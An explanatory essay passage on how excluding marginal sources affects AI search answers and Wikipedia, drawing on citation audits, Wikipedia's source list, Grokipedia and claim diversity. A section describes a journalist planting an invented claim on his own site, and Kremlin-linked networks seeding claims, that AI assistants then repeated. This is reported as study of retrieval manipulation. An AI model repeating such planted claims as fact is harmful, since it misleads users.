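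The loss would probably be smaller with a better collection. Experts wrote the articles between 2011 and 2013, and nobody had updated them since, so they could hardly cover the debate of 2026. Age may not be the whole explanation, because curated mode also failed to address the question in 55% of evaluations about historical context, though some of that history may be recent. But 670 articles are a tiny part of what reputable sources contain, so the 48.5% for this archive is weak evidence of how much a collection of current newspapers and official documents would have covered.

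The 6% and 35% flag rates are even harder to compare, because reviewers could flag a curated article only for being outdated and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, which is too few to tell how consistent they were.

A flagged page was also not necessarily wrong. In their written comments on web pages, reviewers objected most often that the outlet was partisan, that the page was an opinion piece, or that the answer cited a secondary report when the original was available. They were mostly judging the type of source, as people do when they exclude sources. Of the answers with a flagged source, 84% contained no made-up statements, compared with 92% of other web answers, and that difference too could be due to chance.

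In several cases, reviewers noticed that Evrópuvefur had a better article than the page the web search had cited. The redundancy assumption held in those cases, and readers would have lost nothing if the weaker page had been excluded.

### Asking a model to prefer trusted sites

The instructions for web mode included a list of trusted sites, but nothing forced the model to use them. To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran the 287 questions twice more, once with the list and once without it. With the list, 21% of 1,183 citations went to listed sites, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. An unlisted site can be good, so these percentages measure only how closely the model followed the list. Anyone who wants to exclude sources has to block them in the search software, because asking the model to avoid them has little effect.

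The sites the model cited in the experiment also differed from those in the main study in ways the list doesn't explain. Web mode never cited the broadcaster RUV in the main study, but in the experiment it cited RUV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model and search tool were the same, but the researchers collected the citations in a different format and on different days. A search system can therefore leave out a major reputable source without anyone deciding to exclude it.

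### What AI search engines cite

Commercial AI search engines mostly work from the open web, and several recent audits have examined what they cite. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. Of all the sites that came up, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 38% in both kinds of results, and the rest only on Google or Bing. The AI search engines together therefore reached many additional sites, but each answer cited fewer pages, 4.3 on average compared with 10.3 on a conventional results page.

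The 37% probably exaggerates the difference. The audit compared the pooled results of six AI engines with those of two conventional ones and counted only the first page of conventional results, so some of the "new" sites may have been on Google's second page. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that every AI engine except ChatGPT favoured less popular sites, but their averages clearly support this only for Copilot and Gemini. The averages for the others were close to Google's or Bing's.

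*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google products in December 2025: ordinary search results, the AI Overviews that appear above them, and Gemini. The study used 11,500 queries, plus a separate set about American politicians.

| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
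| First-listed sources from those sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Sources on politicians with a medium or low credibility rating | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

The AI products were also less likely to cite government and educational institutions. But an unpopular site, such as a small trade journal's, is not necessarily marginal.

The credibility ratings are a more direct measure, and the differences in them are small. They come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that had rated only about half of the sources on politicians, so the comparison leaves out many sites, perhaps including the most obscure. Zhang and colleagues used the same website and found that AI engines were no more credible overall than conventional ones. Gemini scored lowest, partly because 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, which the website rates slightly below the middle of its scale.

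Some reputable sources are missing from AI answers because their publishers have opted out. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that both Google Search and AI Overviews often used, including Reuters, the BBC, the *New York Times* and *Nature*. Grossman and colleagues found that all 21 had opted out of Gemini. If Reuters confirms a blogger's story, the story has migrated to a reputable source, but Gemini may still be able to cite only the blogger unless another outlet has copied the Reuters report.

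AI search engines also cite text that other AI systems wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Detection software classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

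The true share may be higher than 16%, because the software missed about 31% of the 105 articles Allaham and Diakopoulos tested from sites known for publishing AI text. An AI-generated page can be accurate, so 16% is not an error rate. But a page that only rewords an existing article makes the article's claims seem better corroborated than they are.

### A planted claim

In 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily a false claim could get into AI answers. He had received a tip that people were influencing ChatGPT and Google's AI tools through posts on their own websites, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote an article on his personal site about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing the results of a contest in South Dakota. The claim was invented, but Einarsson and colleagues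 report that mainstream AI assistants repeated it as fact within a day.

Presumably no other page ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so a search would have found nothing to contradict Germain. But a true claim that hasn't yet reached reputable sources is in the same position. When a niche website reported that Baltimore's buses would get listening devices, a search engine would have found one obscure page and no confirmation, as it did for Germain's contest. Counting sources can't distinguish the true claim from the false one, so somebody has to call the transit agency or the contest organisers in South Dakota.

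Others have tried this for political ends. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a network of Kremlin-linked sites in a third of the tested responses. Later research concluded that chatbots cited such sites mainly because authoritative sources had published very little on the questions asked. Open search is therefore most vulnerable on the subjects that reputable sources cover worst, where excluding marginal sources is also likely to lose the most information.

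An AI answer can cite good sources and still repeat a false claim from a bad one. Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was scheduled for that night. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only one of them, a satirical sports account on Facebook, said he had won.

### Wikipedia's list of discussed sources

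Germain's article would have had little chance on Wikipedia, which rules out most self-published material whether or not the site is on its list of frequently discussed sources. The list has five main categories:

- **Generally reliable:** editors normally accept the source in its areas of expertise.
- **No consensus:** editors disagree, or the answer depends on the circumstances.
- **Generally unreliable:** editors should normally look for something better.
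- **Deprecated:** editors have agreed that the source should not be used, with rare exceptions such as what it says about itself.
- **Blacklisted:** the software blocks links to the site, usually because people kept adding them as spam.

Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, stress in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that the list summarises earlier discussions and is not a set of inflexible rulings. Editors are supposed to judge each use of a source. For example, a government statement may be biased, but it is good evidence of the government's position.

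According to Baigutanova and colleagues, 20.1% of English Wikipedia's articles cited at least one listed site in March 2022, but only 0.17%, or about 11,000 articles, cited a site in the two strictest categories, deprecated and blacklisted. That share was 0.95% before the list began in 2018. After a site was deprecated or blacklisted, the median time before an editor removed a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds.

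The 0.17% shows how thoroughly editors apply the list, but not how much information is lost, because a fact left out for lack of an acceptable source leaves no citation to count. Baigutanova and colleagues tracked citations rather than the sentences they supported, so it is unclear how often editors found a better source and how often they deleted the claim. Wikipedia keeps almost all past versions of its articles, so researchers could sample the removed citations and check what happened to each claim. This would be one of the most direct tests of the redundancy assumption.

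The answer might depend on the language. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found that only 15% of the 60 sites on Russian Wikipedia's list were also on the English one. English Wikipedia blacklists the online newspaper Lenta.ru, but Russian articles cite it often. The same report can therefore count as having reached a usable source in one edition but not in another.

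### Donna Strickland

A subject also generally needs coverage in independent sources before it gets its own Wikipedia article. This can delay an article even when nobody doubts the facts. On 2 October 2018 the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics for a method of producing short, intense laser pulses, which she and Gérard Mourou had published in 1985. Wikipedia had an article about Mourou but none about her. A volunteer had declined a draft about her that May because its references did not show that she qualified for an article. Editors put one online on the day of the prize.

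Her discovery had been in a reputable journal for 33 years, and the Optical Society, a professional body, had elected her its president for 2013, so no fact had to migrate from a marginal source. The draft lacked enough independent writing about her, which the prize prompted within hours. The delay was a little over four months from the volunteer's decision, but it could have lasted indefinitely if the Nobel committee had chosen somebody else.

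The rule may be only partly to blame. Wikipedia's separate guideline for academics takes such posts into account, so the volunteer arguably should have accepted the draft. The case also has survivorship bias, since it is famous only because she won.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched on 27 October 2025, is a comparison case with looser rules on sources. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares nearly all of its articles (883,858), collected in its first few days, with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles, using Wikipedia's own categories for the sources.

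| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

More than half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Among the rest, 11.7% cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

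Part of the increase is due to length, because Grokipedia's articles had about twice as many citations. Wikipedia also has an advantage when its own editors' ratings are the standard. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar pattern with ratings that other researchers had compiled from expert sources: the worst-rated sites had three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's. (Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation but did the study independently.)

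Grokipedia's looser rules let in academic sites as well as worse sources. Nineteen of the 100 sites it cited most were academic. Wikipedia's top 100 included only two academic sites but more news outlets. This may be partly because Wikipedia prefers secondary sources, such as a newspaper's account of a study.

The study compared text and citations but did not check accuracy, so it can't show whether Grokipedia contains true claims that Wikipedia's rules keep out. The citation shares suggest where to look for such claims. Blacklisted sites supplied about one in 1,000 of Grokipedia's citations, and generally unreliable sites supplied more than fifty times as many. Of the matching Wikipedia articles, 21.8% also cited at least one generally unreliable site. Disputes about outright bans therefore concern much less material than everyday decisions about whether a weak source is good enough.

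### Larry Sanger's objection

The bans still attract the most criticism. In September 2025 Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia and left in 2002, put forward nine reforms, one of which would let editors cite banned sources with a note on how different groups rate them. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he calls the list ideologically one-sided and says that editors treat it as strict policy although it has no official status. *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report* (HaeB and Bri, 2025), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that he objects in particular to the treatment of right-wing American outlets. Editors have deprecated Breitbart, the Daily Caller and the Epoch Times, and rate the *New York Post* and much of Fox News as generally unreliable.

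In the comments, one editor ruled out abolishing the list but came to support regular reviews of its entries, since an outlet can improve and the original discussion may have been unbalanced. The same editor argued that an encyclopedia should describe current knowledge and not give minority positions extra space in case they gain support later. Another editor agreed that some ratings are questionable but thought that this did not discredit the list as a whole.

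Sanger has a point about political bias, which a count of lost claims wouldn't measure. If most of the excluded outlets lean the same way, the true claims that only they report will tend to lean that way too, and omitting even a few of those claims will tilt articles about politics. But the names of the excluded outlets don't show how many such claims there are, or how many false ones would come with them. Regular reviews of the ratings would help outlets that have improved, but they wouldn't help editors use a true story from an outlet that deserves its bad rating.

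Readers who saw Sanger's notes could judge such a story for themselves. But Baigutanova and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.3% of visitors to a page click on a citation, so a warning would have to be in the article's text to reach most readers.

Wikipedia later banned Sanger for canvassing, or recruiting people to sway a discussion. He told 404 Media that a "mob" had blocked him for trying to bring in a more intellectually diverse group. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* replies that he was allowed to propose the group, but that the way he recruited for it broke rules meant to keep discussions fair.

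### The range of claims in AI answers

Even if a claim is in a source that an AI system can use, the system may not mention it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims language models make about a subject. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, the diversity of the answers is

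*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Suppose a model makes four different claims about a topic. If it makes them equally often, *D* is 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and the other three make up 5% each, *D* is only 1.8, and someone who reads a few answers will mostly see the same claim.

Wright and colleagues compared the models with the top 40 Google results for each topic, and every model had a narrower range of claims. Newer models generally had a wider range than older ones, though larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones of the same period. Giving models search results to work from widened the range, more so for topics about the United States, where the search results were more varied. On topics specific to other countries, the models' answers without search results were closer to English Wikipedia than to Wikipedia in the local language.

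The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a wider range of claims is not always better. The gap might exist partly because the models repeat fewer of the web's mistakes. But *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) looked only at valid answers, in two subject areas, and found that leading models often gave the same few standard answers when many others were available. Removing errors therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.
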